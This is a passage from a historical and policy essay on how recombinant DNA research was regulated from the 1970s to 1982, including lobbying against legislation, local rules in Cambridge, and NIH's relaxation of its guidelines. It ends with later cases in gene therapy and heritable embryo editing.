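Besides the penalties, scientists and officials feared a law would fix the rules in place while knowledge was changing quickly. They also feared what Fredrickson called "Balkanization", different rules in every state and town. Some lawyers thought the constitutional protection of free speech might extend to experiments. Fogleman concludes that banning biotechnology experiments because of what they investigated would probably be unconstitutional, but that rules limited to protecting health and the environment would be acceptable.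 The constitutional argument was therefore weak against most containment rules.

Universities lobbied hard. Harvard, one of the most active, wanted federal rules that would override stricter local ones, because its home city, Cambridge, had just suspended the university's research. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a mid-1978 report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities.

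When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Representative Harley Staggers, a committee chairman, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Congressional staff found procedural errors in the draft, and another congressman, Paul Rogers, wrote a replacement that restored the strong override. For a short time, Harvard was writing a law meant to regulate it and other institutions, which is a direct example of P4.

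Kennedy wanted towns to keep the right to set stricter rules. His bill and the House bill both passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Fredrickson's account links Congress's fading interest to appeals from scientists. In Chira's account, the dispute over local rules looks at least as important, since Senate aides expected the bill to fail unless it overrode local rules in some way, and they heard that Kennedy was losing enthusiasm. Lobbying could have contributed to both the fading interest and the dispute. Both bills would have extended the NIH guidelines to companies, so the dispute, which was largely about universities and their neighbours, helped leave companies unregulated.

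In January 1980, Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much milder bill that would only have required companies and others not bound by the guidelines to tell the government what they were doing. Congress took no action on it. By then it was easier to argue against legislation, because nobody knew of any harm from recombinant DNA.

### Britain's advisory group

Britain could bind companies without a new act of Parliament because it already had a general law on health and safety at work. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to assess the hazards of proposed experiments and recommend precautions. Its members included scientists, representatives of the public and four nominees of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. The union nominees could speak for laboratory technicians.

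Reporting was voluntary at first, and companies were reluctant. Ministers' written answers in *Genetic engineering and manipulation* (Hansard, Parliament's official record) list six companies with which the group discussed the problem, including Glaxo and ICI. From 1 August 1978, new regulations required laboratories to report planned experiments to the group and to the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive, which existed to enforce workplace safety law and not to promote biology, had to ensure that laboratories sought the group's advice and followed it.

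Companies also feared that the group's members would reveal their secrets. In December 1977 the group decided to try a procedure under which only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality could examine commercially sensitive proposals. The TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and had not signed by January 1978, according to Hansard (1978). Until they signed, the group could judge such proposals without them. Hansard's *Genetic manipulation* records that three of the four later signed.

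A sub-committee worked on the procedure for these proposals. It had a chairman and 13 members, ten of whom worked for drug and chemical companies. Shirley Williams, the minister responsible for science, defended the special treatment, arguing that the work could be very valuable to the country and its industry. Britain had put outsiders on the committee and made a safety agency responsible for enforcement, but companies still had considerable influence over who saw their plans. If a union representative was not allowed to read about an experiment, he could do little to protect the technicians from it.

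### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the United States, the nearest equivalent to the British union members was a board of citizens in Cambridge, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scheffler traces the board's origin to February 1976, when Harvard placed a small notice in a local newspaper about a meeting on plans to "renovate" laboratory space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

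Several Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed.

Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. At public hearings he asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory somewhere remote than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. Like many of his constituents, he had long lived with industrial hazards near people's homes. He suspected that his father had died from a disease caught at work.

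The city council used its public health powers to suspend recombinant DNA work for three months, and later extended the suspension by four more. It also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders, a former mayor and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and monitoring of researchers' health. The board wrote that it had never worried about the universities losing grants or staff, a concern the scientists could hardly avoid.

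The council's ordinance of February 1977 banned P4 experiments and created a city biohazards committee to oversee the universities' committees. The council based the ordinance on the city's duty to protect public health, so it applied no matter who paid for the research.

The delay hurt the scientists' research. David Baltimore, by then a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. One Harvard laboratory said that without the moratorium it could have pursued a discovery that a University of California group made in the spring of 1977. Chira does not name the discovery, but the date fits the rat insulin gene, which the San Francisco group had cloned with an uncertified plasmid. If so, the Harvard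 laboratory had to wait while a group that broke the rules made the discovery.

### How local rules helped companies to build

Biotechnology companies arrived a few years later, and unlike universities they could easily settle elsewhere. Some in California avoided strict towns. Genentech's lawyer recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco partly because people in Berkeley were marching and chanting "we shall not be cloned". But Scheffler found that Cambridge's ordinance helped to attract companies.

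An international group of scientists founded Biogen in 1978, and by 1980 the company was looking for an American site. An investor warned it about the Cambridge rules, but its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. One of its vice-presidents also argued that the dispute had already taken place in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable.

Biogen's enquiry led the city to discover that it had accidentally repealed its own rules in 1978. The company worked with officials on a new version, which the council passed by eight votes to one in April 1981. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It resisted a full annual review of its permit, because that would have let the city stop the work after the company had spent millions on a building.

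The supervision had some force. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink by mistake, while the company was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. Biogen's president had to answer officials' questions and collect water from nearby sewers.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, a neighbouring city with no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and the city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. The company gave up on the site and rented space in Boston, where it met more opposition and had no room for manufacturing. It moved to Cambridge in 1982. Somerville's lack of rules had not guaranteed that a company could operate there, because the city could still write some after the company had chosen a building.

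Local approval mattered most to lenders. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices, and venture capitalists preferred to pay for scientists, so companies needed construction loans. A bank could lose money if neighbours later stopped the work, so lenders and landlords asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that it had approved a company. The industry's association in Massachusetts began urging other towns to adopt similar rules, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations on recombinant DNA. Scheffler notes in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that activists and populist mayors had at first asked for local rules, but later the biotechnology association and property developers did.

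Scheffler's evidence on why these companies chose Cambridge is good because it includes their internal documents. It does not show that the rules created the Boston industry. The universities were a powerful attraction anyway, and California's industry grew quickly under lighter local rules. But the evidence does undermine the claim that outside supervision must drive a new industry away, since companies can put up with fairly strict rules if they expect them to last.

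Cambridge is also a better example of possible capture than NIH. The city began as a suspicious outsider, but it was losing factories and needed tax revenue. When officials revived the biohazards committee in 1980, they told it "not to obstruct such activity". In 1982 Vellucci privately warned the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there. The association's model ordinance later moved approval from public hearings to local health boards. Part of this change may have been reasonable, since people had become less afraid of the technique, but the city now had a financial interest in approving the work.

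### Autonomy and public trust

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He thinks self-governance may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but eventually produces "reactive distrust". According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), other scholars have similarly complained that the biologists endangered trust in science by leaving the public out of the main discussions about risk.

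Events in the Boston area give this criticism some support. Residents of Somerville, whom nobody had consulted in the 1970s, fought the Genetics Institute in 1981. A year later, no citizens came to oppose Biogen's larger plant in Cambridge, where a citizens' board had helped write the rules. But Biogen was also promising jobs, and consultation had not reassured everyone. At an earlier hearing on the company's first laboratory, a former member of that board had said that she and her neighbours were very frightened.

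Some of the distrust also came from the scientists' own warnings. A Somerville alderman asked how his constituents should feel about something that had frightened biologists five years earlier. A more open conference would have spread the same alarm, perhaps more widely. We cannot tell from these episodes how much of the public's distrust came from exclusion and how much from the warnings.

Defenders of the scientists reply that only experts could have classified the hazards, since a town meeting could not work out which plasmids could move between bacteria. But experts can have interests too. *Dealing With Experts*, an article from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, argued at the time that people's estimates of risk and benefit partly reflect their own stake in a technology. Experts were needed to estimate how likely a bacterium was to survive outside a laboratory, but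 that estimate does not settle how much risk the neighbours should have to accept. Cambridge's board addressed that question by adding its own conditions to the scientists' containment levels. The American drafters also had too little advice from specialists in infection, which weakens the appeal to expertise.

The other defence is that the scientists acted before anyone forced them to. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), by one of the few non-scientists who took part, quotes a scientist's praise for their "self denial and social responsibility in the face of strong intellectual temptation". That praise is fair to the people who proposed the moratorium in 1974. By the time of the conference, fear of outside control was also a motive. Fogleman reports that Berg told the participants that if they did not regulate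 themselves, somebody else would.

Congress debated recombinant DNA while many people were alarmed and still passed no law, which strengthens this defence. If the scientists had waited for a law, the country might have had no national rules at all. But lobbying by the scientists and their universities helped prevent a law, and without that lobbying Congress might have passed one that covered companies too.

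## Whether evidence or interest relaxed the rules

NIH began to loosen its rules on recombinant DNA at the end of 1978, and by 1982 few of them remained. Most of the scientists involved say they had learned that the risks were small. Their critics say that researchers, companies and governments wanted the rules gone and got their way before anyone had done the main tests. The dispute bears on P4, the premise that rule-writers share the developers' interests. The strict rules of 1976 do not refute P4, because people with those interests also decided when strict rules were no longer necessary.

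### What NIH relaxed

NIH promised in its 1976 guidelines to revise them frequently but included no procedure for doing so, and Fredrickson recalls that they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH's advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977 and presented it that September. The new version took effect on 2 January 1979, after two public hearings, 170 letters and a long review by government lawyers.

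The new version exempted many experiments that biologists now judged harmless. It lowered the containment required for others, including much of the work with viral DNA, and gave universities more of the responsibility for applying the rules. It also set out how to change the rules, or abolish them once they were no longer needed. NIH kept its bans on the most dangerous experiments but could now make exceptions.

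The drafters of the 1976 guidelines wanted to start with strict rules and relax them only when evidence supported it. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, point out that the new guidelines instead suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

In January 1980 NIH let most experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, go ahead at P1, the lowest level of physical containment, and it soon exempted most of them. In 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for approval. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 only a few vestiges of oversight remained, and that local institutions were in charge of them.

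In 1980 and 1981 NIH received serious proposals to abolish the committee and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code, and some of the Asilomar organisers supported these proposals. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the guidelines compulsory but relaxed them further.

### Why many scientists stopped worrying

By about 1978, Berg and other signers of the 1974 letter regarded their earlier fears as exaggerated. More than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had shown no sign of harm. Where anyone had checked, the altered bacteria competed poorly with ordinary ones. Growing evidence also suggested that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that attendees did not know how often DNA moves between different organisms. Berg and his colleagues gave these reasons for their change of view while arguing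 that Congress should not pass a law, so they had a motive to make the evidence sound conclusive.

The 250 studies are weaker evidence than they seem. If one study in 100 caused noticeable harm, there would still be an 8% chance that 250 studies would cause none. If one in 10,000 did, the chance would be more than 97%. The studies could rule out frequent harm, but most biologists had feared a rare disaster.

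The evidence about K-12 was better. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review it. K-12 could not establish itself in a normal intestine. Some researchers had tried to make it harmful by adding genes that help related bacteria cause disease, and had failed, so somebody adding a frog gene was unlikely to do it by accident. On 14 July the meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants agreed foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain.

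Fredrickson says that a working group at Asilomar had already made similar calculations about K-12, but the debate moved too quickly for people to absorb them. The Falmouth meeting therefore partly corrected a mistake made in 1975, when molecular biologists heard from too few experts on infection.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, probably provides the best support for the evidence account. In 1974 he responded to the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop some of his own experiments and argued for tighter restrictions. He then spent years building and testing the weakened strain of K-12 that NIH certified. In April 1977, before Falmouth, he told Fredrickson that he no longer thought foreign DNA in K-12 was a danger to people. Self-interest does not easily explain his change of mind, because looser rules would make his strain less necessary,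 although the rules also restricted his research.

### Introns as safety evidence

Another reason for confidence came in 1977 with the discovery of introns, stretches within the genes of higher organisms that bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that picked up an unknown human gene would therefore usually be unable to make the protein. Some biologists at Asilomar had already doubted that *E. coli* would turn animal genes into proteins, but nobody could explain why it might fail until introns were found. The discovery made "shotgun" experiments with an animal's entire DNA look much safer.

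The discovery of introns is useful evidence against the view that interest alone relaxed the rules. Nobody had been looking for introns in order to loosen the rules, and lobbying cannot explain a discovery about how genes work.

But introns prevent only one kind of accident. Researchers who wanted bacteria to make a human protein used synthetic genes, as Genentech did, or copied the DNA from RNA after the cell had removed the introns. Many toxins are the products of bacterial genes, which generally have no introns. DNA from an animal virus could also become dangerous by getting out of the bacterium and into an animal's cells, which can remove introns.

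### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH designed an experiment to test this last danger. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. It infects mice very easily, and the antibodies they produce are simple to detect, so testing on mice would be a sensitive way to detect infection. They and their colleagues inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into K-12, and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. Infection would show that gut bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal.

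The bacteria did not infect the mice. The team also measured how infectious the viral DNA was on its own, without a bacterium or the virus's protein coat. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at starting an infection. An injection of 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was still enough to infect a typical mouse. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

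The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading European biologists, planned a similar test in February 1976. It eventually tried various combinations of polyoma and bacterial DNA on mouse cells in culture. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, none was as infectious as polyoma DNA itself, and most were much less so.

These experiments tested the fear that started the controversy, when Robert Pollack objected to putting a tumour virus's genes into a gut bacterium. Their results could also have gone against the researchers who ran them. But the experiments covered only one virus, one strain of bacterium and two kinds of rodent, so applying the result to human tumour viruses or other bacteria required further argument.

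### Wright's and Krimsky's objections

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests settled the controversy and that the technical problems remained unresolved. The interests she names are those of national governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and sections of the public. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on Cambridge's review board, had raised similar doubts in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

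One of their objections is that the Falmouth meeting answered a narrow question. Gorbach's letter was about whether K-12 itself could become an epidemic strain. But a worker might swallow K-12, and the bacteria could pass their plasmid to a hardier strain before they died. Some participants complained afterwards that the meeting had reached no agreement about this route, and that some of the evidence they heard was worrying. The reassuring part of the discussion reached the public quickly. Ten days after Gorbach wrote his letter, the *New York Times* printed an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", but the scientific papers from the meeting did not come out until 1978.

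Companies also asked for changes. In November 1976 the *Washington Post* reported that the drug industry was trying to change the rules. Government officials met representatives of the drug manufacturers' association in October 1978 and May 1979. Fredrickson confirms that NIH met drug companies while completing the revision, though it also met environmentalists who wanted stricter terms.

Countries competed as well. When the Berg letter was about to appear in 1974, European biologists worried about falling further behind the United States. One told Charles Weissmann, a member of EMBO's council, that the Americans were creating a closed shop, because they had obtained the first results and would keep exploring them while asking everybody else to stop. In February 1976, before NIH had issued its guidelines and before anybody had tested polyoma, EMBO's committee on recombinant DNA described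 the draft rules as "the upper limit of stringency necessary".

### Which came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1976 | The press reports that drug companies want different rules |
| January 1977 | NIH's committee begins the revision |
| June 1977 | Specialists review K-12 at Falmouth |
| September 1977 | The committee presents its revision |
| January 1978 | Virologists at Ascot, England, recommend much lower containment for viral DNA |
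| March 1978 | A court refuses to block the Rowe–Martin experiment |
| July 1978 | The government publishes the proposed new rules |
| October 1978 | Officials meet the drug manufacturers' association |
| January 1979 | The new rules take effect |
| March 1979 | Rowe, Martin and colleagues publish their first polyoma results |

For K-12, the order of events supports the view that evidence relaxed the rules. The committee started its revision before the Falmouth meeting, but specialists already knew by then that the strain was weak, and the committee presented its proposals three months after the meeting. The drug manufacturers' meeting in October 1978 came too late to explain rules that the government had published in July. The manufacturers' earlier complaints might have had some influence, but the committee also had good scientific reasons to act.

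For viral DNA, it is much harder to argue that the evidence came first. In December 1977 John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, told an NIH hearing that American containment levels for this work were too strict. Six weeks later NIH and EMBO held a joint workshop at Ascot. The virologists there concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than working with the virus or its DNA, and usually less. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978. A lawsuit to stop the Rowe–Martin experiment was still before a court when the workshop met. Rowe and Martin had organised the workshop with Tooze, so they helped to recommend looser rules before they had the results of their own test.

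The Ascot argument was still reasonable. Laboratories already grew whole tumour viruses under moderate precautions, so it made little sense to demand a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, for a fragment of the same virus. But the argument assumed that a bacterium would not carry the DNA to places the virus could not reach. The polyoma experiments were meant to test this assumption. The people at Ascot could not have known the results, but NIH may have known them before it finished the new rules, since Rowe and Martin worked there and papers take months to publish.

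Scientists were only partly responsible for the delay. The lawsuit was filed in May 1977, and the rules required maximum containment even for an experiment to test whether it was necessary. In his memoir, Fredrickson says the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks. Critics can fairly object that the scientists reached a conclusion before doing the test, but some opponents of the research had tried to prevent the test.

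A self-interested motive does not make a test worthless either. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that EMBO wanted its polyoma experiment partly to reduce regulation, but the biologists' hopes would not have affected whether a culture became infected. Self-interest did more damage at Ascot, where the participants relied on their judgement and most worked in a field that would benefit.

### Relaxation in several countries

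Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. If they had done so independently, this would be good evidence that the risks were low, because companies and politicians differed between countries while the bacterium was the same everywhere.

But the countries were not acting independently, because Americans and Europeans could each cite the other's looser rules as a reason to relax their own. EMBO's committee called for looser rules in November 1977, and within weeks France's main research body had drafted guidelines with similar containment levels. The committee and the French authorities also approved an experiment with fragments of adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory, although the United States then required the stricter P4 for such work. At the NIH hearing in December, Tooze said that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules prevented, and the *New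 York Times* reported this. After NIH had relaxed its own rules, EMBO endorsed the American version for Europe and urged European governments to remove any remaining differences, since stricter rules would put their biologists "at a disadvantage".

Britain is a better test, because trade union nominees sat on its advisory group and could speak for the technicians who would be exposed first. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, but the two then became similar again, partly because of a new method of assessing risk that Sydney Brenner had devised for the advisory group. It combined separate estimates of how likely a foreign gene was to reach a person's cells, how likely it was to be active there, and how much damage it would do. This was a more careful way to relax the rules than a general statement that K-12 was safe. EMBO's committee advised other countries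 against adopting Brenner's method.

According to critics, fear of foreign competition also overcame the British unions' reservations. Either that fear or evidence of low risk could explain why the union nominees accepted looser rules, so their acceptance does not show which was responsible. Their acceptance would be stronger evidence of low risk if they had given scientific reasons at the time.

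### Hazards that nobody tested

The evidence covered some fears much better than others.

| What people feared | What biologists had to go on when the 1979 rules took effect |
|---|---|
| K-12 becomes an epidemic strain | Deliberate attempts to make it dangerous had failed |
| K-12 passes a foreign gene to hardier gut bacteria | Transfer looked unlikely with the approved plasmids, but specialists disagreed about the wider risk |
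| Animal DNA produces a harmful protein by accident | Introns made this unlikely for most natural genes |
| Bacteria carry tumour-virus DNA into an animal | The Ascot argument, and polyoma results that nobody had yet published |
| Proteins from altered gut bacteria cause immune reactions | Reasoning from K-12's poor survival, and no test comparable to the polyoma experiments |
| Altered microbes damage crops | The opinions of experts on plant disease, and no comparable test |

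These gaps matter less than the table might suggest. If K-12 could neither live in the gut nor pass on its plasmid, it had little chance to cause immune reactions there, whatever protein it made. The disagreement about transfer to hardier bacteria was therefore more important than the lack of a separate test for every harmful protein.

The reasoning also depended on K-12, and researchers soon wanted to use other hosts. In the early 1980s NIH relaxed its rules for baker's yeast and a common soil bacterium, which had not been examined at Falmouth or in the polyoma experiments. There were other grounds for thinking yeast safe, since people had eaten it for thousands of years, but by then NIH was relaxing its rules faster than it was testing the risks.

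NIH was more careful about cloning genes for powerful toxins and DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. It kept its bans on this work in 1979, and when it lifted them in 1982 it still required researchers to get approval. This is consistent with following the evidence, since the findings about K-12 did not show that botulism toxin was any less poisonous. But few companies wanted to clone that toxin, so the restrictions cost them very little. A better test of whether interest influenced NIH is whether it kept rules that were expensive for industry when it lacked evidence for relaxing them. Its treatment of viral DNA suggests that researchers, at least, did not always have to wait for such evidence.

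Scheffler found that some companies around Boston preferred settled requirements to the chance of a sudden ban. Industry could therefore use its influence to seek predictable rules as well as loose ones.

### The later safety record

Nobody has reported a public-health disaster from ordinary laboratory work with recombinant DNA. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes such work as "generally safe" by 1982, and scientists have done far more of it since, mostly under light precautions. Many people reasonably conclude that the risk was low. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation of the rules to a better understanding of the risks.

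A rough calculation shows how much we can learn from the record. Suppose that in 1978 someone thought there was a 10% chance that the research would cause one detectable outbreak every ten years on average, and a 90% chance that it would cause none. After thirty years without an outbreak, she should reduce the 10% to about 0.5%. But if doctors would trace only one such outbreak in ten to a laboratory, she should reduce it only to about 7.6%.

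Researchers did many later experiments with few precautions, so the record provides more evidence about such work than the 250 early studies did. It provides much less evidence about experiments that researchers avoided or kept doing in secure laboratories.

None of this shows that NIH was right to relax the rules when it did. The careful person of 1978 had to act on her 10% estimate, because she could not know what would happen over the next thirty years. Someone who plays Russian roulette once has a five-in-six chance of surviving, but surviving does not make the decision to play sensible. Whether NIH decided well depends on what its officials knew, how bad an accident might have been, and what would have been lost by waiting for better evidence. For viral DNA, waiting for the polyoma results would probably have meant a delay of about a year from the Ascot meeting, and less from the day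 the new rules took effect.

The same reasoning is a defense of the people who asked for caution in 1975. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar should disregard the technique's later benefits and the absence of harm. By that standard, the restrictions of 1975 may have been sensible and the relaxation of 1979 hasty, even though the danger turned out to be small and nothing went wrong.

### How much research the rules delayed

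Walters estimated in December 2000 that Asilomar and NIH's committee had set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gave no calculation, and as a former member of the committee he had some reason to think well of its work. His figure is still plausible as an upper limit. The tightest restrictions lasted four and a half years, from July 1974 to January 1979, but biologists completed hundreds of studies in that time and cloned the genes for several hormones.

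An average of two or three years would hide large differences between laboratories. One that studied bacterial genes might hardly have noticed the rules, while one that wanted to clone viral DNA might have had to wait for a place in a P4 facility. There were other burdens too. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time as director of NIH between 1976 and 1978. European governments paid for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that looser rules soon made obsolete.

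Several of the people who had first asked for caution came to think it too burdensome. Watson changed his mind soon after signing the 1974 letter, and Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process, as Grace records. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm, complained that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that its committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Anyone who thought the hazards were imaginary had to see the whole delay as a waste. Singer's objection was more moderate, because she could believe the original caution was right and still want NIH to respond faster to what biologists had learned.

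The restrictions also had benefits that did not depend on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and the geneticist George Church have named better physical precautions in laboratories as one of Asilomar's most important results. These precautions protected people from ordinary viruses and bacteria, which biologists had been handling on open benches.

### Records that could settle the argument

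Wright suggests that genetic engineering may be the best-documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory. By 1978 NIH had published four volumes of documents, totaling more than 4,000 pages. But the public record is least helpful on the disputed points, because officials and scientists who wrote for publication knew their opponents would read it.

Successive drafts of the containment levels would be more useful. The evidence probably mattered if the committee changed the levels for K-12 after Falmouth, but if it had already settled on the lower levels, the meeting mainly supplied a justification. Historians could also check the minutes of the 1978 and 1979 meetings with drug manufacturers against the drafts from before and after each meeting, to see whether NIH adopted requests that had no scientific support.

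Wright also cites transcripts of the Ascot workshop and of an NIH meeting on gut bacteria in August 1976. These could show whether scientists expressed more doubt among themselves than in public. The letters from dissenting participants at Falmouth and NIH's replies would show whether officials investigated the possibility of transfer to hardier strains or merely noted it. NIH's files on safety experiments it considered but did not fund would also help, because an agency that wanted to know the answer would have had to give a scientific or practical reason for leaving a serious hazard untested.

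*A Controversy On Tape* also describes interviews that historians recorded with many of the participants from 1975 onwards. The early interviews are especially valuable because nobody yet knew how the research would turn out. But the speakers were often still fighting over the rules, so a letter or memorandum from before the polyoma results would be better evidence of what NIH intended to do if the mice became infected.

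## Where caution held in genetics

By 1982, eight years after the Berg letter, NIH had dropped most of its rules on recombinant DNA. In some other parts of genetics, people have held back for much longer, even though somebody stood to gain by going ahead. Five things could have offset that incentive: a body that can refuse permission, a publicly visible victim, organised opponents, weak prospects of early profit, and agreement among the few people able to do the work.

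### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, often with a weakened virus as the carrier. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a hereditary liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Drugs and a strict diet mostly controlled it. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers hoped to develop a treatment for babies with the severe form of the disease. On 13 September 1999, they infused him with an adenovirus carrying the gene he lacked, and he died four days later.

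The trial was already supervised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States and has to allow such trials before they begin. According to Live Science's *Science history*, the agency later found that Gelsinger's liver function was too poor and his ammonia too high when he entered the trial. It also found that the team had not told volunteers about laboratory animals that died after higher doses, and that other participants had suffered serious side effects. The FDA could have stopped the trial, but, like NIH in 1977, it depended heavily on researchers to report bad news about their own work.

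The lead researcher, James Wilson, had a financial interest in the result. According to Steinbrook's textbook chapter on the case, Wilson helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries in gene transfer, in 1992. Genovo also provided much of the funding for Wilson's institute at the university, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gelsinger Family and University Settle* reports. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2021) cites a later newspaper estimate that his shares were worth $13.5 million, though Wilson says he made much less. When the university approved the arrangement, its internal papers implied a value of $28.5 million to $33 million.

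None of this shows that money caused the mistakes. A researcher without shares might have made the same ones because he was eager to be first. But the university knew that one of its leading scientists could become rich if the treatment worked, and its own ethics committee was one of the bodies meant to protect the volunteers.

The university's gene therapy trials stopped after the death. Gelsinger's family sued and settled. In February 2005 the federal government settled its own claims that the researchers and their institutions had made false statements about the study. The university agreed to pay $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center in Washington $514,622, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death* (2005) adds that the terms required more oversight by the ethics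 boards that review research on people. The university's payment was about 4% of the lower estimate for Wilson's shares, so it alone would have done little to offset the incentive, but the halted trials and damaged reputations were much larger penalties.

According to Live Science, the death stalled the field for a decade. Investment later returned. Bloomberg's *Doctor whose drug killed teen returns*, from about 2015, reports that a dozen gene therapy companies were worth a combined $20 billion and that Wilson had links with two start-ups. In 2023 the FDA approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

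Gelsinger's death had such an effect partly because the harm was easy to see. He was a young man whose name was public, he had been fairly well, and he died in hospital within days of the treatment. By contrast, Martin Cline's unapproved attempt in 1980 had caused no evident harm, and the penalties fell mainly on Cline. But the researchers treating Gelsinger moved quickly until he died, and others slowed down only afterwards, so gene therapy fits the argument from incentives better than it first appears to.

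### Heritable editing of human embryos

The gene therapies now in use change cells in one patient's body, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Editing an early embryo can alter every cell of the person who grows from it, including the eggs or sperm, so that person's descendants may inherit the change. Those descendants would bear much of the harm from a mistake, and nobody can ask for their consent.

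In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had developed from embryos he had edited. He said he had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a simpler way to prevent him from passing it on, so the girls faced an unknown risk for very little medical benefit, though He Jiankui could claim to be first. Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that CRISPR-Cas9 breaks both strands of the DNA, and that several studies of human embryos found this could cause large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome.

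A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. Like Cline's punishment, the sentence came too late to protect the people he had experimented on, but it gave other scientists a strong reason not to follow him. For several years, nobody else announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

The law was another reason. Hunt counts 70 countries that prohibit heritable editing. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used the FDA's budget law to bar the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately altered embryo. Congress has to renew the ban with each budget. If it didn't, the FDA would have to decide whether to allow such a trial.

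It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from prison and the law, because the technique was also too crude to sell. Amander Clark, who studies reproduction at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was "a non-starter". She changed her mind because of a newer method called base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Doctors have used it to treat children with leukaemia and a baby with a rare metabolic disease, and two studies in 2026 applied it to human embryos. Clark said the work restored the possibility of treating embryos with gene editing, though other scientists warned that significant obstacles remain.

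Investors had become interested before these studies appeared. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technologies, and one of the organisers said he wanted to get investors talking to companies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that some of those present hoped to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. It names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups aiming to edit embryos. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

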